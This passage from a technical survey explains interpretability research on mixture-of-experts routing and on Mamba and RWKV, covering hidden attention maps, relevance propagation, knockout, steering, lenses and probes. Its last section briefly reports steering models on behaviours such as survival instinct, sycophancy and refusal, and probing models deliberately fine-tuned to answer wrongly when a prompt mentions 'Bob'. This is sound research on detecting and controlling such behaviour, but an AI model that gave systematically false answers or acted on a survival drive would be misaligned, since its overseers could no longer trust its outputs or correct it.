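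The low scores at k = 10 are evidence against experts specialising in broad domains. The rise with k is weaker evidence that they specialise in narrow tasks, because merging small clusters into large ones hides differences, so the score tends to rise with k for any kind of expert. An expert that promoted closing brackets, words about bees and the names of Iranian provinces could also score low on broad clusters and high on narrow ones. The measure therefore can't distinguish an expert with one narrow task from an expert with several unrelated ones.

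### Predicting all of an expert's routing

Lasy and colleagues tried to account for every token that the router sends to an expert, not only those on which the expert has its largest effect. Their method, RouterInterp, explains routing with the features that sparse autoencoders find in the residual stream. These features suit the problem well because the router is linear, so it can only use information that a linear operation can extract.

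To find the features that matter to an expert, they define its margin:

mᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x) − τᵢ(x)

Here hᵢ is the router's score for expert i, and τᵢ is the threshold hᵢ must exceed for that expert to run. In OLMoE, which runs eight experts per token, τᵢ is the eighth-highest score among the other experts. If an expert scores 2.1 against a threshold of 1.8, its margin is 0.3. A feature that contributes 0.5 to that margin is decisive, because without it the margin would be −0.2 and the expert would not run. The method estimates these contributions from gradients and favours features that contribute more on tokens the expert receives than on tokens it doesn't.

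The researchers took each expert's 20 most predictive features, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's features would all fall in one cluster if it had a single coherent domain, and would occupy about 16.6 clusters if they were a random assortment. The average was 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. The features that trigger an expert are therefore more closely related than a random set, but they cover far more than one topic.

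The random figure assumes that all clusters are the same size. If they were unequal, the figure would be lower and the experts would look closer to random. The clustering could also understate how specialised the experts are, because it groups descriptions by meaning. An expert that did one job in many settings, such as closing brackets in algebra, statistics and physics, might appear to have several unrelated specialisms.

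RouterInterp uses 45 features per expert for the written explanations. For each feature, it shows the language model passages where the feature was active, including some where the router chose the expert and some where it did not. The language model then writes one description that covers all the distinct patterns. For a randomly selected expert in gpt-oss-20b, the description lists bruises and other physical injuries, code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and components such as diodes and resistors.

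A second language model used each description to judge 100 passages, 15 of which contained tokens that the router had sent to the expert. The average F1 was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. A table of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens scored 0.30 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.34 on OLMoE. The gain over the table on gpt-oss-20b is about 65%, although the conference abstract gives 57%. In a small check on 150 examples, two people agreed with each other 81% of the time and with the model's judgments 86% of the time, so the scoring seems reasonable.

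An F1 of 0.49 still leaves a lot unexplained. On gpt-oss-20b, average precision was 0.47 and average recall was 0.64. At those rates, a description would correctly identify about 10 of the 15 positive passages and wrongly flag about 11 of the other 85. The test may also be easier than real routing, because each negative passage contains no tokens that went to the expert. An expert in either model receives about one token in eight, so such passages are unusual unless they are very short.

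Anyone with the model's parameters can calculate the router's choices exactly, but the choices are hard to describe in words because each one depends on many features at once. Lasy and colleagues trained a classifier to predict routing in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. It scored 0.28 when given only the strongest feature on each token and 0.79 when given 128 features.

### Why two studies of OLMoE disagree

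Both studies used language models to label OLMoE's experts, but one concludes that experts perform narrow tasks and the other that they serve many unrelated features. Most of the difference seems to come from the examples each study used.

| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the label should capture | Where the expert changes the residual stream most | When the router picks the expert |
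| Examples behind the label | 20 of the expert's top 40 snippets | Chosen and unchosen passages for each of 45 features |
| Positive test examples | 10 more of the same 40 snippets | 15 passages with at least one token sent to the expert |
| Negative test examples | 10 snippets on which other experts were active | 85 passages with no token sent to the expert |
| F1 from answering "yes" every time | 0.67 | 0.26 |
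| Typical F1 on OLMoE | Above 0.8 | 0.60 |

The scores are hard to compare because F1 depends on the balance of positives and negatives in the test. Suppose a scorer using a given label accepts 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. With ten of each, the F1 is 0.80. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, the scorer accepts 12 positives and 17 negatives, and the F1 falls to 0.55. Converting RouterInterp's average precision and recall on gpt-oss-20b to a balanced test would give an F1 of roughly 0.7.

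But balance doesn't explain everything. Lasy and colleagues also tried Herbst and colleagues' labelling method on their own test, and it scored only 0.305 on OLMoE, slightly below the table of frequent tokens. The labels for 19% of experts were so narrow that they scored zero. The scorer's instructions were also stricter and told it to reject passages that merely shared a word or topic with the label.

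The sampling probably matters most. An average OLMoE expert receives about 250,000 of every 2 million tokens. Herbst and colleagues' labels are based on 20 snippets, and the test examples come from the same top 40, about 0.06% of all the snippets. A high score therefore shows that an expert's strongest effects have something in common, but not whether the label fits what the expert does on typical tokens.

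Some labels were too narrow even for the top 40. One OLMoE expert was labelled as completing common abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 examples. The other nine included the beginnings of "Answers" and "jungle", file paths and web addresses. The label scored 0.46.

It still makes sense to focus on strong effects, because when an expert receives a token and adds almost nothing to the residual stream, that token is weak evidence of what the expert is for. Lasy and colleagues' test counts such tokens the same as any others, so it may exaggerate how mixed the expert's useful work is.

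The two studies also differ in whether they describe an expert's input or its output. The role-playing expert mostly receives common connecting words such as "and", "of" and "into" in certain contexts, but it promotes gaming terms such as "raid", "spell" and "damage", so the two approaches would describe it differently. Lasy and colleagues suggest that experts may group tokens by the processing they need rather than by what they mean.

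These conclusions are more compatible than they seem. The evidence for mixed specialisation better describes which tokens experts receive, while the narrow labels describe what many experts do when they are most active. To find out which description covers more of an expert's work, a researcher could sample tokens in proportion to the size of the expert's output and count how many fit the label. The researcher could then disable the expert only on tokens that don't fit the label and measure how much the model's predictions worsen, which would show whether the rest of the expert's work matters.

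### Routing as geometry

Wang and colleagues argue that any specialisation must be explained by how the model arranges its hidden states (the residual stream vectors the router receives, after rescaling) rather than by the experts themselves. Their reason is that the router is a linear map, so it gives similar scores to similar hidden states.

Their Proposition 1 makes this precise. Let P be the router's matrix, and let hᵢ and hⱼ be the hidden states of two tokens. Let Π be the operation that keeps only the r directions that account for most of the data, and let I be the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged. Then

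‖P hᵢ − P hⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The left side is the difference between the two tokens' expert scores. The first term on the right is the distance between the tokens along the main directions, multiplied by the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector in those directions. The last term covers the remaining directions. If the router stretches vectors by at most a factor of 2, the tokens are 0.1 apart along the main directions, and the last term is negligible, then their scores differ by at most 0.2.

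The proof splits hᵢ − hⱼ into the part that Π keeps and the part it drops, then applies the triangle inequality.

Close hidden states are guaranteed to get similar router scores, but distant ones can get either similar or different scores. For example, if a router reads the first two coordinates of a vector and ignores the third, the vectors (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) get identical scores even though they are far apart. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in five models. Their abstract calls similarity "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert usage, but their data support only the claim that it is sufficient.

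Similar router scores can still select different experts, because a tiny change can push an expert across the cutoff. The minor directions affect this selection. When only the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 directions were kept, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) describes a router with no trained weights. Each expert keeps a running average of the hidden states it has received, and each new token goes to the experts whose averages are closest in direction to the token's own hidden state, with a small correction to keep the load even. In a model with 1 billion parameters, this router spread tokens more evenly than trained routers did, and the model's predictions were only modestly worse. This suggests that grouping similar vectors is a large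 part of what a trained router does.

They also explain why a router and its experts come to match. When a token goes to an expert, training adjusts both the expert's input weights and its row of the router's matrix along the direction of that token's hidden state, so both become weighted sums of the hidden states the expert has received. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, removing the router's direction from the chosen experts' input, with the routing held fixed, hurt predictions more than removing comparable directions did, so the experts also use the information that selects them.

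If the geometric account is right, explaining routing is at least as hard as explaining hidden states. Wang and colleagues give examples of unintuitive routing. They took solutions that 60 reasoning models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the routing. They compared pairs of lists by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one.

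Solutions overlapped by about 60% both when different writers solved the same problem and when the same writer solved different problems. Repeated solutions to the same problem by the same writer overlapped much more. The writer's habits evidently affect routing at least as much as the problem does.

The 60% figure means little by itself, because two random lists would also overlap by 60% if each contained three quarters of the experts. The result also doesn't refute domain specialisation, because every text was a solution to a mathematics problem, and a mathematics expert would be useful for all of them.

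Routing on a prompt can also differ from routing on the model's answer. In Ling-mini, pairs of related prompts used nearly identical experts, but during generation the routing stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, even a difficult exam question and a history of Wimbledon activated almost the same experts until generation began.

Wang and colleagues tested this by keeping only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b. The model's loss on prompts rose by less than 10%, but its loss on generated text rose substantially. They suspect the late layers are already preparing the opening of the answer, which is much the same whatever the question. ERNIE-4.5, which does not produce a separate reasoning section, showed no comparable collapse. Both labelling studies used text from the Pile, so their labels may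 miss what experts do while a model reasons.

### Why unrelated features might share an expert

Geometry allows dissimilar tokens to share an expert, but doesn't explain why training would favour it. Lasy and colleagues give two arguments.

The first extends the argument about interference from neurons to whole experts. Anatomy and diseases appear in the same medical texts, so an expert that handled both would often process them at once. Bruises and resistors seldom appear together, so one expert can hold a separate procedure for each with little interference.

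The other argument concerns load balancing. Left alone, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest receive too little training. Developers often prevent this by adding a load-balancing loss, a penalty for uneven use. Suppose the penalty applies to a small batch of only legal text, in a layer with eight experts. To keep the load even, the router has to send about an eighth of the legal tokens to each expert. If the next batch contains only recipes, each expert gets about an eighth of those too, so every expert is trained on both subjects.

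The strength of this argument depends on how much text the penalty covers. OLMoE's batches contain 4 million tokens, enough for a wide range of topics, so the argument applies only if training balances the load over much smaller pieces. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) found that balancing over the whole batch produced better models and more interpretable specialisation than balancing over the small pieces into which training divides it. Whole-batch balancing slowed training by 5.8%, or by 2.6% when combined with a weak penalty on the small pieces.

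Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. They write each hidden state as

hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ,

where μ is a direction that all tokens in the batch share and ξᵢ is what distinguishes token i. If the router responded to μ, it would favour the same experts for every token, and the load would be uneven. Their Proposition 2 shows, for a simplified penalty and small scores, that a router with a nearly perfect balance must give μ almost the same score for every expert, so that μ has no effect on the choice. In a batch of legal text, μ would include whatever marks the text as legal, which is exactly what a domain expert would need. Because μ changes from one small batch to the next, the router also gets no stable set of directions to rely on. In practice the penalty is only part of the training objective, so they expect the effect to be partial.

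Ahrac and colleagues measured the penalty's effect on the router. They trained two models from the same starting point on about 50 billion tokens. One used the standard penalty, and the other adjusted a separate bias for each expert, raising it when the expert received too few tokens, so that balancing never altered the router's weights. They compared the directions of the router's rows in three layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarities were 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the penalty, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 without it.

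They interpret this as an erosion of specialisation. The similarity alone doesn't establish that, because a component that all the rows share adds the same amount to every expert's score and so doesn't change which experts are selected. The natural test of Lasy and colleagues' argument would be to train a matched pair like this and label the experts in both, but nobody has done so yet.

### Overlapping experts and distinct paths

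If each expert handled its own region of the input space, different experts would receive vectors that vary along different directions. Tian, Xu and Li tested this in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (July 2026), using three layers from each of six models. For each expert, they found the 128 directions that best captured the variation in its input. They then measured the distance between different experts' sets of directions, and divided it by the typical distance between an expert's overall set and the sets for small neighbourhoods within its input.

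A value well above 1 would indicate that experts handle distinct kinds of input. The 18 values ranged from 0.78 to 1.06, with a median of 0.97, so inputs vary about as much between experts as within a single expert. However, the measure ignores differences in the experts' average inputs, which could reflect some domain specialisation.

Despite the overlap, the router's choices aren't arbitrary. In all 18 layers, the chosen experts' directions accounted for more of a token's hidden state than those of a comparable set of other experts. Additional experts can also improve predictions, so they aren't redundant. Tian and colleagues tested this in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE by adding a token's chosen experts back one at a time, in order of their scores. The added expert improved the next-token prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive. Experts with similar inputs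 can still process them differently, so an analyst can't infer what an expert does from its input alone.

One response is to study sequences of experts, or paths, instead of labelling single experts. Ye and colleagues recorded the top-ranked expert for each token in nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with identical paths often had related meanings. Words for exhibitions in English and Chinese shared one path, and words for cholesterol, sugar and similar substances in three languages shared another. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon took different paths depending on whether it marked a type in Python code, introduced a list or separated hours from minutes. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) likewise describes paths that specialise in punctuation, people's names, verbs of speech or expressions of time, including in models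 with ordinary routing.

The geometric account makes this coherence less surprising. Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, so tokens that share one probably have very similar hidden states. Ye and colleagues also grouped tokens by clustering the hidden states themselves, and an automated screen rated at least 95% of those groups interpretable too. Groups based on the part of the hidden state visible to the router were more varied, with ten tokens from one group including 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.4 for the full hidden state. Paths therefore seem to reflect what a token does more than how it is spelled, but there are far more of them than anyone could label by hand, whereas each layer has only a few dozen experts.

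## How can a state space layer be read as attention between tokens?

Expert layers don't change attention, so an analyst can still look up how much weight each head gave to each earlier token. State space layers have no such weights, because they update a state and read from it without comparing one token with another. But the output of the recurrence is a sum of earlier inputs, each with its own multiplier. An analyst can compute those multipliers and arrange them in a table much like an attention map.

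### Unrolling the recurrence

Start with an empty state and the update rule given earlier, sₜ = Aₜ sₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ. Substituting each state into the next gives

s₁ = B₁ x₁

s₂ = A₂ B₁ x₁ + B₂ x₂

s₃ = A₃ A₂ B₁ x₁ + A₃ B₂ x₂ + B₃ x₃

The output is yₜ = Cₜ sₜ, so multiplying the last line by C₃ gives the third output. In general, the weight of token j on token t is

wₜⱼ = Cₜ (Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ ⋯ Aⱼ₊₁) Bⱼ

where the bracket contains one A for every token after j, up to and including t. A token's weight on itself is just Cₜ Bₜ.

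*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025) derives these weights for Mamba. It compares Bⱼ to the key in ordinary attention and Cₜ to the query. The product of the A's has no counterpart in ordinary attention, and it makes the influence of one token on another depend on every token in between.

In a sequence of three tokens with A₂ = 0.9, A₃ = 0.2, and every B and C equal to 1, token 1 has a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 in the third output, token 2 has a weight of 0.2, and token 3 has a weight of 1. If the inputs are 5, 10 and 2, the third output is 0.9 + 2 + 2 = 4.9.

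The low A₃ makes the layer mostly forget the earlier tokens. Tokens 1 and 2 had weights of 0.9 and 1 in the second output, and the third token cut both to a fifth. If A₃ had been 0.9, their weights would have been 0.81 and 0.9. Because its state is a single number, the layer can't discard token 1 and keep token 2, which an attention head could easily do. A larger state gives it more freedom, because Cₜ can read more from some entries than from others.

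In Mamba, a token that clears more of the state also tends to write to it more strongly, because both effects depend on the same step size. Mamba computes this positive step size Δ from the current token, multiplies B by it, and sets A to e^(−aΔ), where a is a learned positive number. With a = 1, a step of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and multiplies B by 0.1, while a step of 1.6 keeps 20% and multiplies B by 1.6.

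Even mild forgetting compounds over many tokens. If A is 0.9 at every token, an input's weight falls to about 0.005 after 50 tokens, whereas if A is 0.99, it falls to about 0.6. *X-VMamba* (2025), which studies image models, calls this decay "vanishing influence" and compares it to the vanishing gradients that made older recurrent networks hard to train.

Hidden attention weights differ from an ordinary attention head's weights, which are positive and sum to one. The weights in the example sum to 1.38, and a real layer's weights can be negative because B and C can be negative. A weight of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean that a token got 20% of the attention.

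### What the maps look like, and how many there are

Mamba runs the recurrence separately on each channel (each entry of its input vector), and every channel has its own state of N numbers. These numbers don't interact, so each one produces its own attention map. A layer with D channels therefore has D × N maps, while a transformer layer has one per head. Ali and colleagues compare a small Mamba image model with 384 channels to a transformer with 3 heads. With N = 16, Mamba's usual setting, the Mamba model has 384 × 16 / 3 = 2,048 times as many maps per layer.

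That count overstates how much there is to inspect. A channel's output depends only on the sum of its N maps, and the channels differ only in their A's and step sizes, so their maps follow a common pattern. There are still far too many maps to inspect by eye, and the number of weights in each grows with the square of the text's length. At 1,000 tokens, one map has about 500,000 weights.

Ali and colleagues compared plots of attention maps from Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text, and found them similar. In both models, links between distant tokens appeared in the deeper layers. Unlike Pythia's attention weights, Mamba's can be negative, but the plots show their absolute values, so negative influence looks positive.

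They then adapted two transformer methods that combine maps into a single explanation. The first, attention rollout, averages each layer's maps, adds 1 to each token's weight on itself to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the layers' maps together. The second, an attribution method, also uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the predicted class is to each layer's output.

Ali and colleagues tested the explanations by blacking out parts of images in order of supposed relevance and measuring how fast accuracy fell. When the most relevant parts are removed first, accuracy should fall quickly, so a lower score is better. Rollout scored 18.8 for Mamba and 20.6 for a comparable transformer, and attribution scored 16.6 and 15.4. When the least relevant parts were removed first, which should do little harm, the transformer kept more of its accuracy under every method. Ali and colleagues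 suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, and they warn against using such scores to rank architectures. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the two kinds of model scored almost the same (0.915 for Mamba-1.3B and 0.909 for Pythia-1.4B, where higher is better).

These results show that the maps contain usable information about which inputs matter, but not that a single weight in a map measures one token's influence on another. Several parts of a Mamba layer make it hard to interpret a weight that way.

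### What the maps leave out

A Mamba layer computes the x in the formulas by passing each token's vector through a matrix, then through a short convolution that blends each position with the few before it, and then through a nonlinear function called SiLU. After the recurrence, the layer multiplies each channel by a gate that depends on the current token, and a final matrix mixes the channels.

The convolution alone can change which token matters most. In the three-token example, if each x is half the current token and half the previous one, token 2 reaches the third output through position 2 (0.5 × 0.2) and position 3 (0.5 × 1), for a total weight of 0.6. Token 1 has a weight of 0.19 and token 3 has 0.5. The hidden attention map still gives position 3 the most weight (1, compared with 0.2 for position 2).

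A gate of zero removes a channel's output, however large the weights in its attention map. Mixing channels can also cancel a token's influence. If token 1 adds 1 to each of two channels and the final matrix subtracts one channel from the other, token 1 has no effect on the result, even though it has a high weight in both maps.

One remedy is to make the attention map cover more of the layer. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) folds the convolution, gate, activations and normalisation into the attention weights for Mamba and two other recurrent designs, Griffin and RWKV.

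A further omission is harder to repair. The map treats A, B and C as fixed, but they depend on the tokens. In the example with inputs 5, 10 and 2, token 3 gets credit for adding 2 to the output. Yet if a different third token had left A₃ at 0.9, the output would have been 15.05 instead of 4.9. Most of what token 3 did was to erase the other two, and the map gives it no credit for that. (Ordinary attention maps have a similar gap, because they don't show why a query matched a key.)

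### MambaLRP: tracing a prediction back to the input

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) works backwards from the model's output instead of using attention maps. It uses a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the inputs of the last layer, then divides those shares among the inputs of the layer before, and so on down to the words. The shares should add up to the same total at every step.

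The simplest version of relevance propagation multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to it. In Mamba, this fails to keep total relevance constant at the gate, the SiLU activation and the recurrence. For example, if the recurrence outputs 2x and the gate is 3x, their product is 6x². At x = 1 the output is 6 but the slope is 12, so the input receives twice as much relevance as the output had. MambaLRP corrects this by treating half of the product as a constant when computing the slope. SiLU multiplies its input by a factor that depends on that input, and MambaLRP treats this factor as a constant, along with A, B and C in the recurrence.

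With A, B and C held constant, the derivative of output t with respect to input j is exactly wₜⱼ. MambaLRP therefore uses the hidden attention weights without building the attention map, and needs only one forward and one backward pass. It also has the limitation described above, since a token gets no credit for making the layer forget.

To test MambaLRP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed words from film reviews, starting once with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured how much the effect on the model's output differed between the two orders. A larger difference means a better ranking. With Mamba-130M, MambaLRP scored 1.98, against 1.19 for Ali and colleagues' attribution method and 0.66 for rollout. On images, the three methods scored 4.7, 2.7 and 2.4, in the same order.

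They also switched off each correction in turn. Without the recurrence correction, the score on reviews fell from 1.98 to 0.58. It fell only to 1.72 without the gate correction and to 1.94 without the SiLU correction. So letting slopes assign credit for changes in A, B and C made the explanations much worse, and slopes seem to be a poor way to measure a token's effect on forgetting, even though that effect is real.

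Ali and colleagues got the opposite ranking in a different test, which compared heatmaps with the true outlines of objects in images. Their own attribution method overlapped the outlines more than the relevance-propagation method did (54% against 50%). The two tests measure different things. In one image, MambaLRP highlighted a watermark in Chinese that had influenced the prediction, which is useful to know about the model but would count as an error against the object's outline. Removing inputs is the more relevant test for finding out what a model relies on.

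Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also looked at how far back in a text Mamba-130M draws information from. They had it continue 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens and listed the ten most relevant earlier tokens for each token it generated. Most were among the last few tokens, but some were spread throughout the text. For example, when the model generated the year of an album's release, the relevant tokens included dates much earlier in the passage.

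### LATIM: following each token through a layer

MambaLRP explains one prediction at a time in terms of the input words. In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) instead wanted a map for each layer that accounts for everything in the layer. They write the layer's output at token t as a sum of vectors, one for each token up to t, and measure each token's influence by the length of its vector.

Once the gate's value is known, the convolution, the gate and the final matrix are all linear, so each can be applied to every token's contribution separately and the results added up. SiLU is nonlinear, so applying it separately changes the total. If two tokens each contribute 1 to the convolution's output, SiLU turns their sum of 2 into 1.76, but applying it to each 1 gives 0.73 twice, or 1.46. The remaining 0.30 comes from the two tokens in combination, and there is no obviously right way to split it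 between them. LATIM still applies SiLU to each contribution separately, which produced a smaller error than the other approximations tested.

In one test, Pitorro and Treviso trained 13-million-parameter models to repeat a string of 50 tokens. Each copied token should draw on its original, so a good map has a clear diagonal line. Another test used models fine-tuned to translate German into English and compared the maps with human judgments of which words correspond. The table gives average precision for copying (higher is better) and alignment error for the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 (lower is better). The ALTI version of LATIM measures how much smaller the layer's output would be without a token's contribution, and ALTI-Logit combines contributions to the final prediction across layers.

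| Method | Copying, Mamba-1 | Copying, Mamba-2 | Translation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| LATIM, vector length | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| LATIM, ALTI | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| LATIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | not defined | 0.50 |

Accounting for the rest of the layer clearly helps, particularly in Mamba-2, but the comparison with MambaLRP is less clear. In the translation test, the figures for hidden attention and the first two versions of LATIM come from whichever layer did best, while MambaLRP and ALTI-Logit cover the whole model. Of those two, MambaLRP did better. Both tests also depend on the assumption that the model relies on the tokens a person would expect, which is plausible for copying but less certain for translation.

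LATIM was more informative when a model failed. Pitorro and Treviso hid several numbers in a text, each with its own label, and asked Mamba-2 for one of them. The 370-million-parameter model sometimes gave the number that belonged to another label, and the maps showed it focusing on whichever label came first. With two labels, the 1.4-billion-parameter model also did better on the first, answering correctly 82% of the time when the correct label came first and 44% when it came second. Steady forgetting would instead favour the most recent label, so the formula for the weights doesn't predict the failure by itself.

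Developers can avoid the error from SiLU by removing the function from the model, which makes the decomposition exact. Pitorro and Treviso continued training a Mamba-2 model without SiLU. Its translation quality was 83.3, compared with 83.6 for a model that kept SiLU and had the same extra training. Both models had an alignment error of 0.46, so the approximation seems to do little harm in practice.

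### Blocking paths between tokens

All these methods estimate influence from a normal run of the model. A more direct test is to set one hidden attention weight to zero and see what changes. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) adapted a technique that researchers had used on transformers to trace how a model recalls facts.

In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is "Beats Music", the relation is "is owned by", and the model must produce the answer at the last token, "by". Endy and colleagues set the weights from the subject tokens to the last token to zero in nine consecutive layers and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. They repeated this with the nine-layer window at different depths in the model and with other source tokens. They used 672 facts that all the models in their main comparison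 got right.

An earlier study, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), blocked a token's path to all later tokens at once. Blocking the path between a single pair of tokens allows a closer comparison with transformers.

| Source blocked from the last token | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Large drop in late-middle layers | Large drop in late-middle layers | Large drop in late-middle layers |
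| Relation | Drop, then sharp rise, in late layers | Drop, then sharp rise, in late layers | Large drop in early layers (GPT-2) |
| Last token itself | Drop, then rise to nearly 1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| First token | Little effect | Little effect | Drop in nearly all models |

The shared result for subjects is the most solid. It appeared in Mamba models of several sizes, in GPT-2, and in versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, so the late-middle layers seem to bring in information about the subject however the model connects tokens. The first-token result likely arises because attention weights, unlike the weights in a state space layer, must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to read often puts its weight on the first token.

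When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's path to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They do not explain this strange result. It calls for caution about the other results too, because it shows that setting weights to zero can do more than remove information. The intervention puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so some of the effect may be unrelated to how the model normally recalls facts.

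The convolution also lets some of a token's influence bypass the blocked position. In the earlier example, where each position blends two tokens, setting position 2's weight to zero only lowers token 2's total influence on the third output from 0.6 to 0.5, because the rest arrives through position 3. In a real prompt, information from the end of the subject similarly reaches the next few positions. The drop for subjects was still large, so this probably makes the measured effect too small rather than creating it. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't explain what the convolution and gate do.

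They also sorted each layer's features by how fast the learned parameters make them decay. A feature here is a whole channel with its own state. Blocking only the slowest third between subject and last token had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, and blocking the fastest third did almost nothing. Most of this follows from the formula. "By" comes three tokens after "Music", so a channel whose A is 0.9 at every token passes on 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 of what it held, while a channel whose A is 0.2 passes on 0.2³ = 0.008. Setting a weight that small to zero can't change much. But the result does give analysts an easy way to narrow the search, because they can tell from a model's parameters which channels tend to decay slowly.

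### How much a map of influence explains

Hidden attention is mainly a practical tool that let researchers apply years of work on transformers to Mamba. Combined with knockout, it also gave causal evidence about which paths matter. Studying whole circuits, in which several components work together, requires other methods.

Reading the layer as attention is also subject to a long-running dispute among researchers over whether attention weights explain what a transformer does. Ali and colleagues themselves cite a 2019 paper titled *Attention is not Explanation*. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) identifies an assumption behind many attention maps, that the vector at each position still represents the token that started there. By the middle of a network, that vector also contains information from many other tokens. A high weight on "Music" might therefore mean that the layer is using information about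 music, the company's owner, or the grammar of the sentence. Mamba has the same problem, and its convolution blends the tokens further.

An attention map can also stay the same while the information passing through it changes. *STAR* (2026) describes a method that edits the hidden states of a robot-control model. After the edits, the model's late-layer attention maps looked much the same and the share of attention on the object the robot was handling hardly changed, so an analyst looking only at the maps would have missed the intervention.

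The weights 0.18, 0.2 and 1 measure how much of each input reached the output, but not what the state represents. This is a serious limit for a recurrent model, because the state holds all the model's information about earlier text. Finding out what the state represents requires examining it directly.

Most of the evidence also comes from pure Mamba models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, while Qwen3.5 and other recent hybrids use Gated DeltaNet. The unrolling still works there because the update is linear in the state, but A becomes a matrix that can erase one association without changing others. If token 3 has the same key as token 1, the layer can overwrite what token 1 stored and keep token 2's entry. It would then be much harder to tell from decay rates which tokens survive. Pitorro and Treviso expect that LATIM could extend to DeltaNet with some changes, but they have tested it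 only on Mamba.

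## Do interpretability methods and findings carry over from transformers to Mamba and RWKV?

Researchers had to derive hidden attention specifically for state space layers, but many other interpretability methods need only a residual stream. Mamba has one, and so does RWKV, another recurrent design, whose layers alternate between a form of linear attention and a feed-forward step. These methods therefore run on both with few changes.

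An interpretability method can work on a recurrent model even if the model solves the task differently from a transformer. Steering, for example, only requires that some direction in the activations affects behaviour. Results from applying these methods to recurrent models since 2024 have been fairly encouraging, though mostly on small models. Whether the mechanisms found match those in transformers is a separate question, and the answer depends on how detailed the comparison is.

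### Steering, lenses and probes

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three methods, starting with steering. They used pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differ only in the final answer letter. One letter matches a behaviour, such as a survival instinct, and the other doesn't. The steering vector is the average activation at the matching letter minus the average at the other. They multiplied this vector by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and added it to the residual stream as the model ran.

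Across seven behaviours, steering changed each behaviour's probability by at most 0.15 in Mamba-2.8B and 0.2 in BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text. These figures come from the most responsive layer, so the typical effect was smaller. Steering had little or no effect on sycophancy or refusal. Among larger models, RWKV-v5 7B responded less than Llama 2 7B on some behaviours, but its response was steadier as the steering multiplier grew.

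Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because all their information about earlier text passes through a compressed state. Their results with ordinary steering didn't support this, so they also computed a steering vector for the state itself. Adding this vector to the state steered both Mamba and RWKV. Using both vectors had only slightly more effect than using one, perhaps because changing the activations already alters the state.

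State steering has the practical advantage that a single edit can persist, whereas ordinary steering adds its vector at every generated token. To get a story in French, the researchers took the difference between RWKV's states for "Use French" and "Write in English", halved it, and added it once, just before the model's response. The same approach could overshoot. When they used a vector for text-message style at double strength, the model's entire story about dogs was "U ok?" These are selected examples, with no count of how often the edits worked.

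The second method was the tuned lens, a refinement of the logit lens. Middle layers may store a prediction in a different form from the last layer, so the tuned lens first passes the residual stream vector h through a trained linear map:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

The tuned lens learns a separate linear map A and offset b for each layer. On Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and an RWKV model of 3 billion, it predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as in transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, both lenses mostly returned the input token. This results from Mamba's embeddings rather than its recurrence. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so a vector that has hardly changed decodes to the token it came from.

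The third test checked whether probes could recover the right answer from a model trained to give a wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned Mamba-2.8B and BTLM-3B on 11 true-or-false tasks, so that each model answered correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and made systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

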